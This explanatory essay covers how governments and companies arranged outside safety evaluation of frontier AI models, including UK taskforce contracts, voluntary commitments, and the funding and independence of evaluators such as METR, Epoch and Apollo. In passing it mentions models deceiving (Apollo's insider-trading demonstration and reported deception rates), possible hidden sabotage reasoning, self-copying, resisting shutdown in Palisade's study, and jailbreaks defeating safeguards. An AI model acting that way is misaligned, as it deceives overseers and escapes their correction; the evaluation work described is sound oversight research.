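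When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) identifies the researcher as Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to take the job.

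### One researcher and a summit in November

Several large AI companies had promised the taskforce that June early and deep access to their models. But access was of little use without tests, and DSIT had no team to write them. Hogarth didn't want to rely on the developers' tests, because companies would then be "marking their own homework".

The taskforce's long-term answer was to hire researchers. Hogarth measured progress by adding up their years of experience at the frontier of AI, which rose from three in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure is odd because it counts a decade of work on image recognition the same as a decade of safety testing, but it does show how little experience the taskforce started with. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), published days before the summit, Hogarth called persuading leading researchers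 to join the government his hardest challenge. He couldn't match what companies paid.

Outside testers could start at once. The taskforce named six partners in September, three more in an October update, and another two on 30 October. SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) reprinted the earlier October update. Neither progress report gives prices or terms, so the last column of this table comes from contract notices and is probably incomplete.

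| Partner | What it was to supply | Known contracts in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assessment of risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit | None |
| Redwood Research | Help with the same work | None |
| RAND | Help with the same work | None |
| Trail of Bits | Study of cybersecurity risks from frontier AI | £658,800 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Two co-founders on secondment, to design tests of social effects | None |
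| Center for AI Safety | Contact with the wider scientific community | None |
| Advai | Research on gains in human ability or on weak safeguards | None |
| Faculty | Research on gains in human ability or on weak safeguards | £487,325 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Study of language models as a tool in the life sciences | £52,776 |
| Apollo Research | Study of the possible loss of human control | None |
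| OpenMined | Software to help governments and researchers work on AI safety | None |

The taskforce introduced ARC Evals as a group that had evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release. That was true, but the group's reputation with the British government therefore rested partly on pilots that it later said nobody should call audits. ARC Evals was also connected to the taskforce through Paul Christiano, who had founded its parent organization and sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

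Apollo Research was five months old when the taskforce announced their partnership. Apollo's *The UK AI Safety Summit*, published before the summit, says the organization had proposed a range of activities to the taskforce some time earlier. On the summit's first day, the taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Apollo's insider-trading simulation suited this program, and the taskforce had very little time to build an equivalent.

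### Where the money went

The contracts were short. According to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register, Trail of Bits started work on cyber evaluations on 24 July, six weeks before the taskforce announced the partnership, for £164,700. A second notice covers two weeks in September for £88,000, and a third covers the six weeks to 30 October for £406,100. Faculty, a British AI company, worked until 3 November, the day after the summit ended. The notice for its £487,325 contract doesn't make clear what the government bought, since it describes the work as "AI Safety Research Services" and adds only that Faculty has a "unique capability".

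The figure for Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, comes from the *Gryphon Scientific* page on Consolidate, a website that collects public spending data. The known contracts total about £1.2 million, little more than 1% of the taskforce's initial budget.

All of it went to consultancies and an AI company that already sold services to clients. The progress reports list the nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk as partners, but these notices don't mention them. Some may have had contracts that are hard to find, or may have worked unpaid or only for expenses. The reports used "partner" for everything from a supplier with a six-week deadline to a group that the taskforce consulted. For ARC Evals and Apollo, the clearer gain in 2023 was probably an official endorsement, which a small nonprofit can show to funders and AI companies.

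### "Independent domain experts"

The American government chose a cheaper arrangement that summer, asking the companies to find their own testers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

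The first commitment in the White House's official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas such as misuse and national security. Companies would develop a detailed testing program covering every major public release, with contributions from "independent domain experts". They would pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, tool use, bias, and models' capacity to copy themselves. Self-copying was ARC Evals' specialty, and the White House included it four months after OpenAI published the GPT-4 test.

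The White House commitments don't name an evaluator or define "independent" or "expert". A company could have met the wording by paying a few biologists to test its model for an afternoon. OpenAI had already done much more than that before the commitment existed, using more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) summarized the promise as testing "conducted in part by independent experts", which leaves open how large a part.

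The text also does not specify what access testers should get, how long they should have, or what a company must do if they find something alarming. ARC's testers had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4 and had not seen the version that OpenAI released, and a company could repeat both restrictions without breaking its commitments.

Under the sixth commitment, developers report the safety evaluations they conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This exception is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But the company decides what is responsible to disclose, and the outside expert gets no right to publish a different view.

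The scope of the White House commitments is unclear. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the testing promise covers nearly every leading model since, but if the frontier moves with the industry, the promise doesn't cover a model that only matches those of a company's rivals. On either reading, the promise concerns public releases, so it excludes models that a company uses only internally.

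After making the White House commitments, the companies at first seem to have given METR no special access, as Stein-Perlman complained in 2024. Apollo began publishing pre-release assessments in August 2024, and over the next two years these covered models from only three of the seven original signatories. METR now lists five of the seven as companies with which it has piloted assessments of frontier risk: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The other two, Microsoft and Inflection, are not on its list.

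The 2023 commitments probably deserve little credit for this, because much of the work came two or three years later, after the companies had written their own safety policies and their models had become much more capable. The commitments did make it normal for developers to claim publicly that outsiders had tested their models. But they created no paid role for evaluators, and an evaluator whom a company turned away had nobody to complain to.

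### The taskforce becomes a tester

In Britain the relationship changed quickly because the taskforce became a permanent body. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a week before the summit, and by its third progress report it had begun testing advanced models before their release. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) reports that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. They had tested publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. ARC Evals had previously covered autonomy, and Gryphon had covered chemistry and biology. The institute's researchers found that even basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, could defeat the models' safeguards. The institute had also released Inspect, a free software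 library for running evaluations, so that other testers could build on its work.

The UK taskforce had one researcher in mid-2023. It has since grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to UK AISI. METR, the nonprofit the government went to for help, had about 30 staff of all kinds in April 2026.

The institute kept contracting outside testers as it hired, which suggests it was not replacing them. For early 2024, it arranged at least five contracts without competition, together worth about £2.2 million after extensions. The largest, worth £1,054,475, was with Faculty for three months' work on jailbreaks, spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) and two other subjects (DSIT, 2024). Gryphon received £392,487 (Contracts Finder, 2024). Trail of Bits was to evaluate safety guardrails for £255,600 (DSIT, *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation*, 2024).

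The other two suppliers, Pattern Labs and Rethink Priorities, were new. DSIT raised Pattern Labs' contract for cyber evaluation from £195,434 to £293,151, and Rethink Priorities' contract for "suites of tasks" from £155,012 to £232,518. Both increases were exactly 50% and came when the contracts were only a few weeks old, so the institute evidently wanted more work than it had first ordered.

The Rethink Priorities contract may have been for work by Apollo Research, which the institute had hired to develop tests for deception. Rethink Priorities was Apollo's fiscal sponsor at the time. The contract notice names only Rethink Priorities, so the connection is a good guess.

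### Buying tests in bulk

In late 2024 the institute changed how it bought outside work. In October it hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations. DSIT (2025) defines evaluations as programs that assess the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, and says the fund is meant to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". In December Rethink Priorities won a £545,000 contract to write capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles where the solver has to find hidden text. DSIT wanted exercises that isolated the individual skills a model would need for a cyberattack.

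These are orders for tests, which the institute's own staff could then run on models that companies had opened to them. This division of work makes sense because a developer may be willing to show an unreleased model to one government body but not to twenty suppliers. The suppliers may include the few people who know how to write a realistic exercise on industrial control systems. But a supplier that only writes the tests doesn't assess the model and has no findings to publish.

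The institute also said it was trying to create a market. A January 2025 notice from DSIT describes it as seeking to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". That month, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) invited suppliers to discuss a three-year arrangement worth an estimated £19.5 million. The services included biology and cyber misuse, criminology, persuasion, autonomous systems and the supply of survey participants. This early notice didn't oblige the department to buy anything.

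Some kind of market had appeared by the summer of 2025. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* had justified the 2024 award to Rethink Priorities by stating that, for technical reasons, no other organization could supply the service. Eighteen months later, 18 suppliers bid to become the institute's partner for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records that 13 of them were small or medium-sized businesses. The department gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. Rethink Priorities UK won the contract, which was worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate.

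This is by far the largest contract for outside evaluation work in these notices, and it went to the British arm of Rethink Priorities, a generalist group. But the group is also an established legal home for smaller projects, and it's unclear from the notice whether Rethink Priorities' own researchers or a project it sponsors would do the work.

Other early partners also kept a connection. RAND's European arm won a contract to develop ways of monitoring AI risks in critical national infrastructure. Stotles' procurement page *CNI Monitoring* names the supplier, and DSIT (2026) gives the value as £348,959 for the six months to July 2026.

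### Did the institute take their people?

The partners supplied some methods and staff, though fewer staff than one might expect. By September 2023 the taskforce had recruited people with experience at two of its partners, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project were to join on secondment. The leaders came mostly from elsewhere. Jade Leung, now the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist and a research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. None of the leaders listed on the institute's website came from METR or Apollo.

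It is harder to trace the movement of methods than of people. The institute bought some of its tests from outside as suites of tasks, and its early interest in autonomous systems followed work by ARC Evals, which had done the most to define that subject. Methods have since moved in the other direction too. In January 2026, METR moved its time-horizon tests, its best-known measurement, to Inspect, software made by the institute, its former customer. METR also lists the institute as both a partner and a funder.

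The British government complemented its outside testers more than it replaced them, but they lost the chance to be the body that tests models on the public's behalf. In 2023 ARC Evals could plausibly have grown into that role in Britain. The institute now has it, with a public budget and direct access to ministers, and outside groups mostly supply it or work alongside it. But like ARC Evals, the institute got its access to models through the companies' voluntary promises.

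### From voluntary testing to audit rules

The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside tester. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent external evaluation of models that pose systemic risk. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models, and adequate security for confidential information. Either a nonprofit such as METR or a commercial firm could qualify.

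A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is sensible in a field with so few evaluators, but it also means that a shortage of them weakens the rule. The EU therefore has an interest in increasing their number, much as the British institute has an interest in its "marketplace".

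In Europe, METR has a technical-assistance contract to advise the European AI Office on its approach and technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR is paid for this work but describes the income as a small part of its total. The contract does not oblige any company to let METR test a model. It may still matter more than another pilot would, because if the office adopts METR's methods, they could shape what every developer has to show, including developers that have never worked with METR.

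American law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Disclosure still gives outside testing some value to a company that cares about its reputation, and it would have cleared up the confusion over METR's access in 2024.

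Two California bills from 2025 proposed different ways to build an audit industry. As introduced, Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification was to be voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This would have given developers a strong incentive to pay for a certificate, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Assembly Bill 1405 would have required auditors to enroll with a state agency. Such a register helps settle who counts as an auditor, but it brings auditors no work unless another law requires an audit.

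The federal government returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. "Auditor" is a more specific term than the "independent domain experts" of 2023, since it usually implies a standard to check against and a report at the end. But the accord has no legal force. The work could go to METR and Apollo or to large accounting firms, depending on whom the companies accept as an auditor.

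Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges go further than the 2023 commitments, which covered only public releases, because embedded evaluators can examine training and internal use. Each company still chooses whom to invite and what they see. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo's staff will see only part of the training data.

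## Funding, access to models and the claim to be neutral

When Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators at Anthropic, he gave METR as an example. Four days later, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was not independent enough, METR had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

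An organization that calls itself independent may still depend on donors who already have a view of AI risk, or on AI companies that let it see their models. Its staff may come from the same few employers it is supposed to judge. It may also want a particular policy, which gives it a reason to prefer some results over others. The five single-service organizations differ in how far each of these applies to them:

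| Organization | Known funding | What AI companies provide | Policy position |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $17 million through the Audacious Project (October 2024); about $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) | Model access and free tokens, but no payment | Wants regular outside risk assessments across the industry |
| Epoch | Nine grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, totaling $47.8 million (June 2022 to October 2026) | Paid projects | None; says it does not lobby |
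| Apollo Research | $1.54 million from Open Philanthropy to start up (June 2023) and $2.18 million later; venture investment (announced January 2026) | Model access and fees at market rates | Wants evaluators embedded in AI companies |
| AI Policy Institute | Names no donor on its home page | Polling needs no model access | Wants oversight of computing infrastructure and safety tests before release |
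| Palisade Research | Donations; about seven months of funding left in December 2025 | Mostly tests models that any customer can use | Wants stronger government action |

### Donors who already worry about AI

Epoch publishes the most detailed accounts of the five. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's grants range from $70,000 for improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark to $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, which is nearly as much as its eight earlier grants combined. The other donors whose amounts are listed gave about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the listed money. Its share of Epoch's whole income is lower, because that percentage excludes a grant from Schmidt Sciences and Epoch's paid contracts, whose values aren't listed.

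Open Philanthropy helped start at least two of the other organizations. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records its first grant to Apollo, made a month after Apollo's launch. In 2022, Open Philanthropy also gave about $1.5 million to ARC, when METR was still a team within it.

METR's supporters are now more varied, and Coefficient Giving isn't on METR's own list of them. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* describes one of its largest gifts, a share of the roughly $38 million that a group of philanthropists brought together by TED, the conference organization, gave for joint work with RAND. METR also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares the $71 million in commitments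 that METR raised in half a year with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since donors may pay commitments over several years.

Critics objected to this funding before most of the grants were made. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias. They also feared licensing rules that would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to those companies and had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* noted when Anthropic proposed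 METR as an evaluator.

Politico's article was mainly about people who advised officials, not organizations that test models or count chips. Critics have since extended the argument to evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among AI companies, evaluators and charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into AI risk. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

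Some of the donors have money in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Bak-Coleman expected the reply that some donors have since moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, but he thought it missed the point because independence also depends on whether outsiders find the arrangement credible.

The best reply is that hardly anybody else was paying for this work in 2022. Foundations that don't worry about AI catastrophe had little reason to fund tests for it. A donor's concerns also affect which questions an organization asks more than which answers it gets. Coefficient Giving has a strong interest in somebody counting the operations used to train Llama 3.1, but no obvious interest in whether the total is 3.8 × 10^25 or twice that. The reply is weaker for opinion polls and demonstrations, because the choice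 of question largely determines what the audience learns.

### Free tokens instead of fees

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and says it has never taken funding from AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens" from them, which amount to free use of their models. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they subsidize much of its work. It doesn't state their value in its account of its funding.

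METR's rule on gifts has become stricter. In 2025 it told prospective donors that it was open to gifts from employees of AI companies who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was generous, since METR could have raised 40% of its budget from people whose employers it was assessing. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

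METR can refuse gifts, but it can't easily do without access to models. *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments and related projects going back to the GPT-4 pilot, and METR labels 19 of them partnerships. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Every listed assessment of a closed model was therefore done with the developer's cooperation.

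METR described some of the consequences in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It stood by its conclusions but wrote that it had set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to a company's redactions and had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

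Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but METR described doing so only for unflattering claims and attributed it to its working relationships. The public probably loses more from METR avoiding comparisons between companies, because a regulator would want to know which one had the weakest safeguards. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

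By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, because evaluators should earn a living from their work as they do in more established industries. Apollo refuses work in which the pay depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It also excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

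Under these rules, a company can't buy a particular result, but it can choose a different evaluator next time. If OpenAI stopped inviting METR, METR would lose access but keep its income. If OpenAI stopped inviting Apollo, Apollo would lose both, and most of its published assessments were of OpenAI's models. METR's approach, however, depends on donors continuing to pay for work that mainly concerns some of the world's richest companies.

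Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor must be financially independent and also able to publish an unfavorable report without losing future business. At the time, Anthropic was arranging to pay Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, an AI company that the British government hired in 2023 and Accenture now owns. METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money for similar trials. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system and said it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run.

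Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk to outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outside parties. OpenAI disputed this.

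One proposed remedy is for governments to license evaluators. Andrew Freedman, the head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, argues that without government oversight evaluators may come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". In 2026, California's governor signed two bills that set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. A license can set minimum standards and partly protect honest evaluators from lenient competitors. But if companies still choose and pay their evaluators, they can pick the most lenient licensed one.

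### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch has no rule against taking AI companies' money. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its partners, along with investment firms such as Bridgewater. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients. It also says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes a project.

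Epoch's most damaging dispute was over releasing FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Most people learned of the arrangement in January 2025, when a contractor complained on LessWrong that Epoch hadn't told many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Some of the mathematicians said they might not have contributed if they had known.

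OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. A developer that trains on a benchmark's solutions can get a high score without making its model better at mathematics. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't do this, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the agreement, and until December they didn't know OpenAI was involved.

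Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and said it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems so that it could test OpenAI's models more fairly.

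The reply was candid, but it came only after others raised the matter. It also shows that the problem began when Epoch signed the contract. Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its list of partners includes two more FrontierMath projects with OpenAI from 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data.

Epoch has another financial interest in the field it measures. It holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Its reasoning is that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, since fast AI progress would probably raise both the stocks and the demand for Epoch's research. But Epoch also publishes data on chips and data centers that investors use. A single report is unlikely to change the value of a diversified portfolio much, so the effect of these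 holdings on Epoch's credibility probably matters more than any financial incentive they create.

### A small pool of staff

In a disclosure that SE Gyges quotes, METR said that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some company staff. SE Gyges praised METR's candor but thought the disclosure understated the problem. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, SE Gyges argued, and under the same rule METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

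Some of METR's ties to AI companies are professional. Xataka names two recent METR recruits, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. METR also has critics outside the AI safety community. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) names David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics.

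METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Under a test in the policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the list. This is a good test, but it relies on METR's own staff to judge how an outsider would react.

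METR also fills in a checklist from AEF-1, a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found large gaps in the checklist. It covers evaluators' work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

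Two of Bak-Coleman's examples come from METR. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. That report's checklist doesn't list his earlier job. In the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks was METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. But disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's reason to please a prospective employer, which METR could have done by taking the person off the project.

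In its defense, METR says it needs people who understand how companies train their models. It told donors in 2025 that companies' safety arguments increasingly depended on such details, and that it had to compete with the companies for staff. Few people without experience at an AI company have this knowledge, so a four-year ban on hiring former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. A narrower rule, barring staff from assessing a recent or prospective employer, would be much less disruptive. METR can follow such a rule more easily now that it has nearly 50 staff and far more money.

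People also leave these organizations for industry. In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, which builds simulated work environments for training AI and aims to automate all jobs. People in the AI safety community complained that money meant for understanding AI risk had paid for research and experience that would now speed up AI development.

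Epoch had never promised to slow AI down, and it describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good. Research on what limits the growth of AI is useful both to regulators and to companies trying to overcome those limits. Coefficient Giving evidently didn't consider Mechanize a reason to stop funding Epoch, since it granted Epoch $8.5 million that same month and much more 18 months later. The grants suggest that Coefficient Giving values the data for its own purposes and doesn't require Epoch's staff to share its views, but they don't resolve the complaint that the data helps both sides.

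### Nonpartisan is not the same as neutral

When the AI Policy Institute launched in 2023, it described its information as nonpartisan and announced that it would pressure lawmakers to act. A group can do both, because it can want a particular law without favoring Democrats or Republicans, and majorities in both parties agreed with much of what the institute was proposing. The word "nonpartisan" is misleading only if readers take it to mean that the institute doesn't care what its polls find.

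The AI Policy Institute's current home page no longer includes the word. The institute calls its research independent there and also recommends policies "from compute infrastructure oversight to pre-deployment safety evaluation". It claims that AI leaders are "unanimously sounding the alarm", citing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That ignores prominent dissenters such as Yann LeCun, long the chief AI scientist at Meta, who has repeatedly dismissed fears of extinction. An organization that wanted only to inform the public would have mentioned the disagreement.

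The AI Policy Institute doesn't publish a list of its donors, so readers can't tell whom it is independent of. Epoch's list shows that publishing one is practical. The omission does less harm than it would at METR, because the institute publishes its poll questions and anyone can judge whether they are fair, while readers of a METR assessment have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

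METR and Apollo also have policy positions, although narrower ones. METR believes the whole industry should adopt periodic third-party risk assessments, and Apollo argues that meaningful testing requires embedded evaluators. Either policy would create more work for the organization that recommends it, but the recommendation could still be right, since the people who do the testing also know best where current access falls short.

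### Results that hurt an ally or a host

These dependencies give an organization reasons to slant its results, but they don't show whether it did. Its conduct is better evidence, especially when it publishes something unwelcome to people it depends on. But a report that AI is more dangerous than a company claimed may displease the company and confirm what donors already feared, while a reassuring report may do the opposite.

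METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning without revealing it in Anthropic's tests, though it considered this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. Anthropic's redactions were relatively small, and METR judged them reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also disclosed more about how it had compared Opus 4 with earlier models.

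A year later, METR's assessment of Anthropic was less favorable. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 "overall understates" how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. METR published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is good evidence that METR hadn't decided on its conclusion in advance.

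ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also said that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" to protect commercial secrets and to avoid showing other developers how to go faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, and that the public therefore had to trust METR's judgment more than was ideal. Anthropic could therefore limit how much of METR's criticism outsiders could check, even though METR was free to make it.

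The 2025 trial of AI coding tools is stronger evidence of neutrality because the result suited almost nobody METR depends on. AI tools slowed the developers down, which was bad publicity for the companies that supply METR's models and awkward for supporters who expected AI to speed up AI research soon. METR released the data and code with the paper (*June–August 2025 progress report*, 2025). Its March 2026 correction lowered the time horizons of recent models, which also went against METR's interest in a dramatic chart.

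Epoch's record after the FrontierMath dispute is similar. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the 25% OpenAI had announced. The gap isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. Still, Epoch published a result that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark. In 2026 it also disclosed errors it had found in FrontierMath. Its research on ways to improve models with little extra compute also weakened the case for compute thresholds, which many people worried about AI risk support.

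Apollo has reported high rates of deception in models made by companies that use its services, and has said that its own detection methods are getting worse. Palisade releases transcripts that critics have used to dispute its interpretation of the shutdown study. Both are good signs, though Apollo's assessments are public only where its agreements with the companies allow it.

The AI Policy Institute has a more mixed record. It publishes its full questions and wrote a poll with a skeptic of regulation, which a group interested only in favorable numbers would be unlikely to do. But it has been slow to correct mistakes. Its home page still has two errors from its first poll, a catastrophe figure that is slightly too low and the mislabeled 82% for slowing AI down. The low figure is probably carelessness, since it makes the institute's case look weaker, but the mislabeled one makes that case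 look stronger.

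## Data providers, testers and pollsters in other policy fields

Organizations in other fields faced these conflicts of interest before AI evaluators and pollsters did. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested products for safety since the 1890s, and credit-rating agencies have long judged how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes energy data and scenarios, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost, and KFF, a health policy charity, polls Americans about health care.

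| | Began | Who pays | How it gets its information | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | 1894 | Manufacturers | Manufacturers submit products | Safety standards, and a label for products that pass |
| Credit-rating agencies | 1909 (Moody's) | Investors until the early 1970s, then mostly bond issuers | Issuers that want a rating supply it | Grades for bonds |
| IEA | 1974 | Mainly member governments | Governments report energy data | A yearly *World Energy Outlook* |
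| CBO | 1975 | Congress | The law lets it request data from federal agencies | Cost estimates and budget projections |
| KFF | 1991 in its present form | Its own endowment, for about 70% | It surveys the public | Free polls, research and news |

The comparisons of AI testing with UL and with finance come from published work. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo, Epoch and UL's commercial arm with a stake in the subject, drew lessons for AI auditing from both. Brookings' *What Is Private Governance?* (2016) describes UL and the rating agencies as private groups whose decisions work like public policy but get little public scrutiny. The parallels with the IEA, CBO and KFF are looser and don't come from these works.

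### When the seller pays for the test

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of a fire risk at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. According to its authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, where miles of new electrical wiring ran close to flammable walls of jute and plaster. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the site. Merrill had already proposed a product-testing service to his employer, an association of fire insurers in Boston, which turned him down. After the fair, insurers and some makers of electrical equipment backed the idea in Chicago, and he set up a laboratory in a hayloft above a fire patrol's horses.

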